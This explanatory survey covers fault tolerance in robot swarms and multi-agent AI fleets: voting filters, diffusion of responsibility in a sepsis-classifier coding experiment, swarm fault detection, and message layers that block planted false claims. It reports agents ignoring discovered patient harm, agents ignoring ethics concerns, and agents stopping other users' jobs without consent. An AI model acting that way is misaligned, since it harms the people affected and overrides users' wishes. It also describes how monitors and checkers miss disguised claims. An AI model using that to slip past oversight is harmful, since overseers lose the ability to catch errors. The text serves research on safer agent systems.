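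Suppose seven agents estimate a quantity whose true value is about 20. Two have current information and report 20 and 21. The other five have read the outdated page and report 40, 41, 41, 42 and 43. A filter that removes two values from each end discards both correct estimates, and the group agrees on about 41. This happens even though the filter works as designed, because the design relies on most agents being healthy.

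A group of 16 agents can tolerate five faulty members. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, more than five will be wrong at once about 0.3% of the time. If half of each agent's failure probability comes from a shared cause, as in the common-cause model, that figure rises to about 5%, almost entirely from occasions when every agent is wrong. Adding agents would not reduce that 5%, just as it would not in a simple majority vote.

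The number of faulty agents can also change during the discussion. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the classical results assume a fixed, known number, but a harmful message can turn healthy agents into faulty ones. An ordinary false claim can do the same when agents repeat it to one another. A fleet of 16 that starts with one faulty agent may have more than five by the time it votes, and the extra rounds of messages the classical algorithms need give the claim more time to spread.

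## Failures of the whole that no single agent checks for

A group can fail even when every agent does its own part correctly. The parts may not fit together, or the group may carry on after the job is finished, and no agent is in a position to notice either problem. Spare agents and voting rules don't help, because no agent is faulty.

### Robots that cannot tell when they have finished

In *From Local Actions to Global Tasks*, Beckers, Holland and Deneubourg describe a group of robots that gathered 81 scattered objects into one pile. The robots coordinated only through their surroundings. Each one reacted to the objects it came across and, by moving them, changed what the next robot would find.

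A person watching from above can see when only one pile is left, but the robots often can't. According to Winfield and Nembrini, simple robots may lack the sensors or computing power to recognise a finished job, and short-range sensing lets each robot detect too little of the area. Robots left running may therefore break up the finished pile and rebuild it somewhere else, even though each one follows its rules correctly. "Finished" may also have only a statistical meaning. For example, a swarm surrounding a beacon is done when its robots are spread densely and evenly enough around it, and someone outside the swarm has to set that threshold.

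A swarm can partly make up for this by pooling its members' opinions. Parker and Zhang (2010), in *Collective unary decision-making by decentralized multiple-robot systems applied to the task-sequencing problem*, developed a method for robots that clear a site by pushing debris outwards. Each robot judges the size of the clearing by how far it can drive in a straight line. Because the robots take random routes, they conclude at different times that the site is large enough. The swarm then decides in three steps:

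1. A robot that thinks the job is done asks each robot it meets whether it agrees.
2. Once the share of "yes" answers reaches a set quorum, the robot commits to the decision and tells every robot it meets to commit too.
3. When it has gone long enough without finding an uncommitted robot, it starts the next task.

Parker and Zhang tested the decision method with 15 simulated robots and 11 real ones. When the simulated robots each polled 15 answers and needed 80% agreement to commit, the swarm committed with an average of only 68% in agreement. The first robot to overestimate the agreement tells the others to commit, and they obey without checking. A faulty robot could presumably make the whole swarm commit in the same way.

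The method also depends on each robot observing something relevant to the whole job. A robot that makes a long drive can tell that the clearing is wide. A robot beside one pile of objects learns little about whether there is a second pile, so polling such robots would mostly yield guesses.

### Agents that could check but don't

AI agents often have much better access to the whole. In a coding fleet, each agent can usually read every file and run the finished program, but it may not do so if no agent is assigned to check the whole. Lin reports that none of Cursor's equal-status agents took responsibility for the whole project, and they kept changing code for long periods without making progress.

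A group can also hold all the necessary facts without using them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts that were each known to only one agent favoured the better one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on other Claude models only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

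### One manager, eight coders and a sepsis classifier

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a fleet with a single agent on a task where neglecting the whole could lead to deaths. The task was to write a program that reads intensive-care records and decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500 and a missed case is fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

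No program could both catch 95% of sepsis cases and meet the cost target. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to about $1,445 even if the program treats nobody else. The cost target allows only 14 treatments, so meeting it means missing at least half the cases. The agents knew both goals and had to settle on a compromise. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught.

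Srinivasan and colleagues tested two setups, running each about 30 times with each of five Claude models. In one, a single agent wrote the whole program. In the other, a manager split the work into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders. The manager and coders ran on the same model as the single agent and shared a folder, but the coders could not message each other. The manager could read files and run programs but not edit anything.

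With Mythos Preview, the fleet's safety score was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6. With two weaker models, it was only about five points for Opus 4.1 and one point for Sonnet 4.6.

### How the harm went unnoticed

Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and record what the agents did about the safety of the whole program. It could record a behaviour only if it found a passage to quote as evidence. The failure tended to develop in this order:

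1. The manager gives each coder one part of the program.
2. The coders rarely run the assembled program on real patient records, so they don't see how many sepsis cases it misses. Averaged across the models, the fleets discovered harm to patients in only 27% of runs.
3. An agent that does discover harm may try to fix it. But it may also say that another agent should fix it, argue that it doesn't need fixing, or finish its own task without mentioning it.

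The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from social psychology for bystanders' being less likely to help in an emergency when other people are present. An agent can be reasonable to keep to its assigned part, since rewriting other agents' work without permission can also do damage.

These behaviours statistically account for most of the gap. Across all five models, the single agent scored an average of 24 points higher than the fleet. The difference fell to four points once the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. This doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers assigned the setups at random but the agents determined whether they tested. Runs with more testing may also have been more careful in other ways.

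### What helped and what did not

Several obvious remedies failed to close the gap reliably:

- **Review.** Each coder needed approval from a paired reviewer, another coder or the manager before finishing. This didn't reliably help even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.
- **Group chat.** All nine agents could discuss how their parts fitted together. This helped a good deal with Mythos Preview but not with Opus 4.6.
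- **Responsibility for everyone.** Every coder had instructions to take personal responsibility for the whole system's safety.
- **Reporting to the manager.** Coders had to pass safety concerns to the manager, who decided what to do.

Two other changes worked better, especially together. In one, the manager made one of the eight coders a safety lead, who was responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any file. In the other, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work, and all the coders received it. The table shows how many points each setup gained over the ordinary fleet.

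| Model | Single agent | Group chat | Safety specification | Safety lead | Specification and lead |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Mythos Preview | +59.5 | +54.2 | +53.5 | +78.9 | +84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | +35.7 | +15.9 | +15.8 | +23.1 | +29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | +34.8 | −2.8 | +7.3 | +37.6 | +36.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | +4.7 | +6.3 | +10.5 | −0.6 | +10.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.9 | +0.3 | +5.3 | +15.9 | +19.1 |

No score can exceed 100%, so the 84.2-point gain in the top row means that the ordinary Mythos Preview fleets caught fewer than one case in six on average. The single agent can't have averaged more than about 75%, well short of the target.

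A higher safety score doesn't necessarily mean a better program, because a program that treats every patient catches every case but costs $4,000 per patient. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore tried to restore the single agent's compromise between safety and cost, and only the combination of specification and lead did so reliably.

The safety lead and the specification seem to work in different ways. Testing, finding harm and trying to fix it accounted for 76% of the safety lead's average benefit but only 6% of the specification's. The specification probably made the coders more cautious within their own parts.

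Appointing one coder worked but telling all of them to take responsibility did not, perhaps because a coder who shares a duty with seven others can still assume that one of them has run the test. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, saw something similar in an earlier experiment, where reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. Having a reviewer may even make the other agents less careful.

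### Different results on other tasks

Srinivasan and colleagues also had agents build a program that recommends 50 news articles. The goals were to keep misinformation to 5% of the list and to reach five million views. False articles generally attracted more views. Neither goal was achievable, because the test set had only 45 reliable articles, which made any full list at least 10% misinformation, and the 50 most popular articles had only 4.3 million views in total.

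This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other four models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A small gap on one task is therefore weak evidence of a small gap on the next. The safety lead alone gained an average of 1.5 points, the specification alone 5.3, and the two together 8.5, compared with 12.4 for the single agent.

Diffusion of responsibility also explained much less of the gap. Testing, discovery and fixing accounted for 16% of it, and that share wasn't statistically clear. The program's design may be the cause. When Shen and colleagues gave agents a similar task, single agents mostly combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as filters for sensational headlines, while fleets almost always left the safeguards out.

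In the third kind of task, agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some with harmful aims such as predatory lending. A language model scored the proposals against Anthropic's published principles for Claude. With Opus 4.1, fleets scored clearly worse than a single agent. With Opus 4.7 they scored somewhat worse, and the gaps were smaller with the other models. Adding an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised the Opus 4.1 fleet's score above the single agent's.

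In Shen and colleagues' version of this task, agents with broad roles noticed the problem and raised ethical concerns by email, but agents with narrow tasks ignored them and later stopped including them. An agent that sees the whole may therefore be of little use if the others can work around it.

### Whether decentralisation is to blame

The sepsis and news fleets each had a central manager, so their failures can't be due to the lack of one. Each manager had the complete task and could have run the assembled program. The coders had no clear duty to look beyond their own parts, a problem that a leader can create by dividing the work narrowly.

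In the consulting tests, too, a fleet's structure seemed to have little effect on how far it scored below a single agent. Srinivasan and colleagues compared a flat fleet of 11 agents with a hierarchy of 12. With Opus 4.7 and instructions that put business first, the flat fleet scored 0.81 points below the single agent on a seven-point scale, and the hierarchy scored 0.95 below. When they included only the four clients with complete data, the order reversed, with the flat fleet 0.68 below and the hierarchy 0.51 below. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 arrangements of 3 to 16 agents and also found that structure had little effect on the gap.

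These results don't support leaderless fleets either, since the best remedy gives one agent authority over every agent's files. A faulty safety lead could presumably do more damage than a faulty coder, but the experiments didn't test this because every agent in them was cooperative.

Srinivasan and colleagues studied only fleets that ran on Claude models. Shen and colleagues did not find a similar gap with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 mini, but neither model allowed a clean comparison, because GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even as a single agent and GPT-5 mini had trouble following the instructions for working in a group.

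### Separate agents for separate users

The agents in those experiments all worked towards the same goals. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that serve different users and share a limited resource. They compared one agent serving everyone with a fleet in which each user had a separate agent, in four settings:

- Between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs.
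- Four programmers each wanted a bug fix included before a release deadline, but there wasn't time to test them all.
- Urgent patients needed appointments at a full clinic, where each new booking displaced a routine one that an agent then had to rearrange.
- Groups of 4 to 16 people shared a food order or a booking, and one person's request limited what the others could have.

The table shows the first three settings for two Claude models. The first two rows give the value of completed work as a share of the maximum possible. The clinic row gives the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without a displaced patient losing theirs.

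| Setting | One agent, Opus 5 | Fleet, Opus 5 | One agent, Sonnet 5 | Fleet, Sonnet 5 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, the single agent fulfilled the request about twice as often as the fleet. The fleets in these comparisons could exchange messages. Without messages, the computing fleets fell to 7% and 2%, but the clinic fleets usually did as well or better, probably because they could still read shared patient notes.

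Much of this loss arises because the users want things they cannot all have, and nobody has given their agents a common goal. An agent that puts its own user's jobs first is doing what that user asked, so a monitor that looks for faulty agents may find nothing wrong, and replacing the agent would not help. The single agent does better partly because it sees every request and can rank them.

The conflict also makes it harder to define a good outcome. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually produced more value for the group, but users whose jobs were stopped would be unlikely to consider those runs successful.

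Some of the loss came from ordinary coordination failures. In computing fleets running Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10% as the fleet grew from four agents to 16. With group orders, someone almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in its context only 47% to 67% of the time. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs and blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them without the block.

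A leader helped in some settings but not others. In the computing fleets, adding an agent that had no jobs of its own and only directed the others improved results at every size. With group orders, letting only a lead agent place the order worked no better than rerunning the failed cases.

### Whether a shared specification can replace a leader

A written specification can give every agent some global knowledge by stating what the whole group is trying to achieve. Someone has to write it, but the agents can then follow it without central control.

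This worked well in two of Paliskara and colleagues' settings. When the software agents knew the release manager's order of priority and a lead announced which fix to drop, they achieved 97% of the possible value. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the priorities alone, and Sonnet 5 agents needed only a further instruction to drop the last fix. These figures come from only five runs per scenario.

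In the clinic, the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. The fleets' success rate rose to 95% with Opus 5 and 92% with Sonnet 5, well above the single agent's, though the single agent apparently worked without these instructions. The earlier failures often came more from a missing rule than from missing information. When the facts arrived over several calls, some agent had all of them by the end in 80% of the cases that Opus 5 fleets missed before the change.

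However, a specification describes only what the whole should be like. A robot instructed to build one pile still can't see how many piles there are. Agents can find out what the whole is like now by running the assembled program, but the safety specification in the sepsis task did not make them do so more often.

If a specification leaves something out, every agent that relies on it lacks that information. Lin's fleet built a first version of a web browser whose design could not grow into a full browser, and he blames the initial instructions. A vague request to implement web standards led agents to spend time on obscure features. They also neglected speed until he added explicit instructions and time limits.

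Shared information can make coordination worse when agents need to act differently from one another. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents on a GPT model choose routes. Adding one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip led the agents to crowd onto one road and leave the alternative nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes if it alone had switched. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents sharing a job queue all tried to get through by sending constant requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

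In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents saw the same record and each chose where to send a request. A group that divided its requests well could complete eight jobs. With the model Sol, groups completed an average of 6.0 jobs when the agents received no number, 5.1 when all nine received the same number and 7.3 when each received a different number. The overall share of requests sent to each option was nearly the same in the last two cases. The different numbers helped because they gave otherwise identical agents a way to split up within each group.

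## Detecting and isolating failed members

If a failure comes from healthy members coordinating badly, there is no faulty member to remove. Voting and filtering limit the damage a faulty member does to a single decision, but it stays in the group and can interfere with the next one. Bjerknes and Winfield concluded from their trials that large swarms must also find failed robots and deal with them. They compared this to an immune response, and suggested that large self-organising systems, including insect colonies and animal bodies, can't work without one. They were surprised that a swarm of fewer than a hundred robots would already need it.

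Partial failures are harder to detect and respond to than complete ones, because a robot with dead motors and a working signal looks healthy to any neighbour that checks only the signal. Robots can monitor themselves, but one whose power supply or computer has failed can't report the fault. Most methods therefore have robots check each other. These methods differ mainly in what a robot compares its neighbour with.

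### Missed flashes

*From Fireflies to Fault Tolerant Swarms of Robots* (Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo, 2009) describes a way for robots to detect failed neighbours, based on fireflies that flash in unison. Each robot flashes its lights and adjusts its timing to its neighbours' until they all flash together. If a neighbour then fails to flash on time, the robot treats that neighbour as failed. Another robot can repair the failed one, take over its task or drag it away.

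This is one of the few methods that researchers have tried on real robots, but Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017) point out in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms* that those tests covered only complete failures. In the Bristol swarm, the method would have detected the dead robots but probably missed the more harmful ones with failed motors, because they could still flash.

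In Shefi and colleagues' method, each robot watches whether its neighbours move. This is difficult while the robot itself is moving, so healthy robots occasionally pause to look. If a neighbour seems too slow, the observer can mark it as faulty and stop steering by it. This isolates a stuck robot without anyone having to reach it or switch it off, whether or not it is still signalling.

### Comparison with the majority

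Tarapore and colleagues wanted to detect any kind of fault without specifying normal behaviour in advance. They simulated 20 e-puck robots that could sense each other up to a metre away. Each robot described its neighbours with six yes-or-no features, including whether a neighbour had been within 15 cm of another robot for most of the past ten seconds and whether it had covered more than 15% of the distance possible at full speed.

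The swarm then reaches a verdict in three steps:

1. Robots exchange their descriptions of each neighbour and keep the version that most of them report, which corrects some of the errors from noisy sensors.
2. Each robot feeds the descriptions into a model of how immune cells interact. The model learns to tolerate behaviour that is common in the swarm and to react to behaviour that is rare.
3. Robots vote on whether each neighbour is normal. Once a robot has received more than five votes on a neighbour, it treats that neighbour's status as settled and passes the result on.

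One feature records whether a robot turns while moving. A stuck robot with slipping wheels may register a turn that never happened, so its neighbours multiply the turn it reports by the distance they see it cover. A robot that hasn't moved therefore scores close to zero.

Tarapore and colleagues report timely detection and few false alarms, and their method lets a designer trade one against the other. They tested it only in simulation. The robots learn what is normal as they go, so the method can keep working when the whole swarm changes its behaviour.

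### Comparison with a simulation

In *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, Millard (2016) gave each robot an internal simulator. The robot simulates what a healthy neighbour would do in the same situation and compares that with what the neighbour does.

Millard first tested this with a single real e-puck in a circular arena, measuring the distance between the robot's real position and the average predicted position. The simulation restarted from the robot's real position every 5, 10 or 15 seconds. A swarm is harder to predict because a neighbour may be reacting to robots the observer can't see. The later version, tested on a simulated swarm running part of the Bristol algorithm, instead analyses a stretch of the neighbour's past behaviour. It runs the simulation several times and calculates how unusual the neighbour's real end position is compared with the simulated ones.

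This comparison doesn't depend on what the majority does, so a robot could detect a broken motor even if most of the swarm had one. But it requires a good model of correct behaviour before the swarm starts work, which Tarapore and colleagues consider a drawback when behaviour changes over time. The comparison would also miss a bug in the controller that all the robots share, because the simulator would contain the same bug and predict the same faulty behaviour.

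### Finding out what is wrong

Detecting a fault isn't always enough to choose a repair. In *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms*, O'Keeffe and colleagues also use six yes-or-no features, but compare a robot's description of itself with its neighbours' description of it. A robot with a dead motor may conclude from its motor commands that it is moving, while its neighbours see it standing still.

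The researchers argue that neither a robot's own description of its failure nor an observer's is sufficient alone. A robot whose program has frozen can't report the problem, and an observer can't tell a robot that lost its sensors and drove into a wall from one whose motors failed beside the wall.

The system declares a fault when the two descriptions disagree in a large enough share of recent observations. It then compares the pattern of features with those of earlier faults. If it finds a similar enough pattern, it reuses the earlier diagnosis, much as the immune system responds faster to an infection it has encountered before. Otherwise, it runs a series of diagnostic tests.

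In *Immune-Inspired Fault Diagnosis for Robot Swarms*, O'Keeffe (2019) tested the system on real robots and in simulation. In one comparison of the two, the system declared a fault when the descriptions disagreed in 88% of 29 observations. He found that diagnosis improved the swarm's tolerance of the faults he tested.

Repair is the weak point, because most current robots can't repair themselves or each other. Many methods only switch the faulty robot off. Timmis and colleagues instead had the swarm contain and repair it, an approach based on granuloma formation, in which immune cells surround an infection to contain it.

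### Repair before failure

O'Keeffe's *Anticipating Degradation* tests whether a swarm does better if worn robots go in for maintenance before they fail. In its simulations, every robot's motors and sensors wore out at different random rates while the swarm collected items. In the predictive strategy, a robot that a detector identified as worn returned to base for repair or replacement. In the reactive strategy, it shut down where it was, and a replacement started from the base.

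The detector, which *Detecting and diagnosing faults in autonomous robot swarms* describes in full, keeps short records of a robot's speed, turning and power use, each with a score. The score rises when the record matches the robot's own recent behaviour, and rises faster if the record also resembles a known fault. It falls when the record matches other robots' behaviour. The detector reports a fault once the score exceeds 1.

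The table shows how many more items the swarm collected with the predictive strategy. The "ideal" columns compare this strategy with a reactive one that had perfect detection and shut robots down at the best moment.

| Setting | 10 robots, same detector | 10 robots, ideal shutdown | 20 robots, same detector | 20 robots, ideal shutdown |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Open arena, robots know their positions | +110% | −3% | +137% | +6% |
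| Open arena, positions through a chain of robots | +109% | −1% | +209% | +3% |
| Corridors, robots know their positions | +65% | −1% | +96% | +20% |
| Corridors, positions through a chain of robots | +950% | +50% | +100% | +16% |

The "same detector" columns exaggerate the benefit of the predictive strategy. The detector typically identified worn motors when they were at 63% of full condition. That is a good time to send a robot home, but shutting robots down worked best when their motors were at about 30% to 60%. The predictive strategy performed about as well as ideal shutdown in most settings and clearly better in some of the corridor tests. It did so with an imperfect detector, and it recovered the robots for further use.

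Shutting down a failed robot also creates an obstacle, even outside corridors. Healthy robots have to go around it, so they spend more time nearby and are more likely to fail there, which makes the obstacle larger.

The predictive strategy did worse than reactive shutdown in one setting, an open arena with five robots that depended on a chain for their positions. They collected 60% less because five robots were too few to keep the chain working. A robot that reached the limit of its range got stuck, and a replacement could do useful work for a while before it got stuck too.

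### Faults that come and go

A fault that lasts only a second or two may end before a slow detector reacts. *Proactive—reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (Oğuz, Garone and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that keep a formation behind a leader. Nearly every robot learns its position from two "parents", which are robots closer to the leader. Each robot also sets up backup routes to the leader through different neighbours before any fault occurs.

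The robot then compares the position data from each parent with the data from the backup routes. If the data from at least half of the backup routes differs significantly from the parent's, the robot switches to a backup until the readings settle. A minimum waiting time stops it from switching back and forth too quickly.

In simulations of 20 robots, the method detected faults poorly when they were rare. With one faulty parent, it detected about 22% of faults when they occurred 1% of the time and about 90% when they occurred half the time. In tests with very little communication noise, the false-positive rate started at 33% and fell below 10% only once faults occurred about 35% of the time. With two faulty parents, it started at 21% and fell below 10% at a fault rate of 15%.

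The harm from a false alarm depends on how the group responds. Suppose a group of 100 has two faulty members, and a detector catches 90% of faulty members but also flags 5% of healthy ones. It will flag about seven members on average, and five of them will be healthy. If the group shuts down every flagged member, it loses more members to false alarms than to faults. Oğuz and colleagues' robots only take a different route for a while, so a false alarm does much less harm.

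Oğuz and colleagues also tested a swarm of 200 robots, in which each robot had a 10% chance of a fault every second. Without protection, the whole formation broke down within 25 seconds. With protection, nearly every robot kept its place until the researchers raised the fault rate to 35% for 20 seconds. By the end of that period, about half the robots were lost, and they did not rejoin the swarm. The researchers attribute the losses to the number of faults. But in their worked example, slightly fewer faults go undetected at the higher rate (3.5% compared with 4%), so something else probably contributed.

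### Tracing claims between AI agents

An AI agent influences others mostly through what it writes, so a fleet can isolate a false claim without isolating the agent that made it. Xie and colleagues built a message layer that does this by intercepting every message, breaking it into single claims and comparing each with a record of claims it has already confirmed. The record also shows where each claim came from and what it depends on.

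- A claim that follows from the record goes through.
- A claim that contradicts the record goes back to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite the message. If the sender keeps repeating it, the layer eventually removes that claim and delivers the rest.
- A claim that the record neither supports nor contradicts is uncertain. In the fast mode, the layer passes it on with a warning label. In the balanced mode, it checks uncertain claims from influential agents, such as coordinators, against outside evidence. In the strict mode, it checks all of them.

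Xie and colleagues tested the layer with three frameworks for building groups of agents. They planted a false claim in each run, either stated plainly or presented as company policy or an urgent security fix. In the table, "usable" means that the group's final result was usable and free of the false claim. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes. The last two columns are averages over the usable runs.

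| Protection | False claim kept out of the final result | Usable | Tokens | Time |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 s |
| Message layer, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 s |
| Message layer, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 s |
| Message layer, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 s |
| Guard that screens whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 s |
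| Guard that restricts message routes | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 s |

The two guards in the last rows blocked most false claims but usually stopped the work too. In a separate comparison, groups without protection used about 7,400 tokens and took 41 seconds. The message layer therefore uses roughly three to eight times as many tokens and four to five times as much time.

The paper's main figure of at least 89% is an average that includes plainly stated claims, which agents often reject anyway. For disguised claims alone, the fast mode succeeded in about 86% of runs. Its lowest success rate was 58%, for claims presented as company policy in one centralised framework.

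Detecting false claims had almost no effect unless they were also blocked. When a protective layer identified false claims without blocking them, it kept them out of 3.1% of final results, compared with 2.2% for groups with no protection. Blocking individual claims also worked much better than blocking whole messages, which succeeded in only 40% of runs.

Early detection also matters because a late correction has to undo more work that other agents have built on the error. In another test, a correction at the second step of a project came after one round of contaminated work on average, and a correction at the sixth step came after 3.9 rounds.

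The false claims came from simulated attackers that did not adapt to the layer. The researchers also built the knowledge base that the layer used for its outside checks. A fleet working on something new may not have such a knowledge base.

### Records of changed beliefs

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording what each agent sends and also any changes in what it accepts. The paper uses "belief" to mean a claim that an agent stores and acts on, without suggesting that models believe things as people do. Each entry includes the belief's strength and uncertainty, the evidence for it, the reliability of the source and how easily manipulation could change it. The system rejects a large change to an easily manipulated belief if there is little evidence for the change.

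The proposal also gives less weight to agreement between agents if their sources are not independent, their evidence is weak, or they seem to be acting together. Agreement between copies of one model would therefore count for little.

Li and colleagues tested a prototype on 1,013 cases of deception involving text and images. A model's direct responses were unsafe in 67.9% of cases, and the prototype reduced this to 8.2% while wrongly blocking 1% of harmless cases. In 400 further cases, agents chose a malicious tool 6.5% of the time without the prototype and never with it. These results are promising for individual agents, but the researchers didn't test the rule about agreement, which matters most for a fleet.

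### Restarting or replacing an agent

A developer can replace an AI agent far more easily than a robot by ending one session and starting another. The new agent has an empty context, so a mistake that existed only in the old context is gone. But the old agent's claims may remain after its session ends, and if the mistake came from the model, a new copy is likely to repeat it.

The available measurements cover only parts of detection and isolation. The recovery times Or reports for simulated faults don't show how much faulty work remains elsewhere. Xie and colleagues kept every agent running, so their results show the effect of removing claims rather than agents. Wu and colleagues found that agents often continue unsafe work they inherit, which suggests that a replacement may also continue its predecessor's faulty work. A direct test would compare replacements that inherit the old files with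 ones that start from the last version known to be good.

### When the majority is wrong

Comparing members with the majority finds the one that behaves differently, which is the faulty one only if most members are healthy. O'Keeffe's detector worked on robots that wore out at different rates, so a badly worn robot stood out. If dust slowed all the robots equally, each would match the rest of the swarm, which would lower the score that is supposed to reveal a fault. The detector's library of known faults might only partly make up for this.

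AI agents are more likely to be wrong together, and when they are, isolating the agents that disagree makes matters worse. Suppose 12 of 16 agents have read an outdated page, and the fleet isolates the four that have the correct information. This fleet would be better off with no detector, because the remaining 12 agree completely and the disagreement that might have alerted a person is gone.

Unusual behaviour is also a weaker sign of a fault in an AI fleet than in a robot swarm, where most members do the same job. A fleet may have one agent that reviews security while the rest write code, and its messages ought to look different from theirs.

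A separate checker avoids the need for a vote, but one that runs on the same model as the agents it checks has many of the same blind spots. Self-review is an extreme case, because an agent reviewing its own message has the same context as well as the same model. In Xie and colleagues' tests, self-review kept plainly stated false claims out of about 85% of final results but disguised ones out of only about 6%. A separate checker with a fresh context might do better.

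Tests, tool output and people outside the group can provide a reference for checking what agents report. If a program crashes when someone runs it, one agent that reports the crash is right even if 15 others say that the program works. Carlini used an established compiler as this kind of reference. Someone still has to consult the reference, and doing so was part of the safety lead's value in the sepsis experiment.

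### What monitoring makes central

Robots can check for missed flashes or vote on their neighbours without a central component. Millard's simulator, however, requires someone to give every robot a description of correct behaviour in advance, and the predictive strategy needs a base where robots can get repairs. Oğuz and colleagues' robots choose their own backup routes, but all the routes lead to a leader. The researchers assume that the leader never fails and that at least one route is free of faults.

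When faults were very rare or communication was noisy, the method, which does not rely on the leader to do all the checking, was 10 to 30 percentage points less accurate than a central detector that collected every measurement. With more frequent faults, the gap shrank to a few points. The comparison favoured the central detector because it started with the correct reference values and a healthy leader.

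Xie and colleagues' layer leaves the agents' connections unchanged and assigns no work, but it adds global knowledge and a form of central control to a fleet, because it keeps one record for the whole group and decides which claims go through. In a centralised fleet, the layer can catch a coordinator's mistakes as well as a worker's. Much of the protection seems to come from the record itself, since the fast mode reached 89% without checking uncertain claims against outside evidence. However, if a false claim entered the record as confirmed, the layer would start blocking agents that contradicted it. Every agent would also have to wait if the layer became slow.

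Li and colleagues want to keep checks local. A check would run only when an important belief changes, and it would involve only the agents that contributed to that change through messages or shared memory. This avoids having one monitor for the whole fleet, but it may conflict with their rule about independent sources. Ten agents might cite ten different articles that all contain the same copied mistake, and a check limited to a few of those agents could easily miss the common origin.

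Xie and colleagues' layer can also process stored messages after a run has finished and trace an error back to the agent that introduced it. Used this way, it can't delay the agents or block a correct claim, but it finds the error only after the fleet has acted on it.
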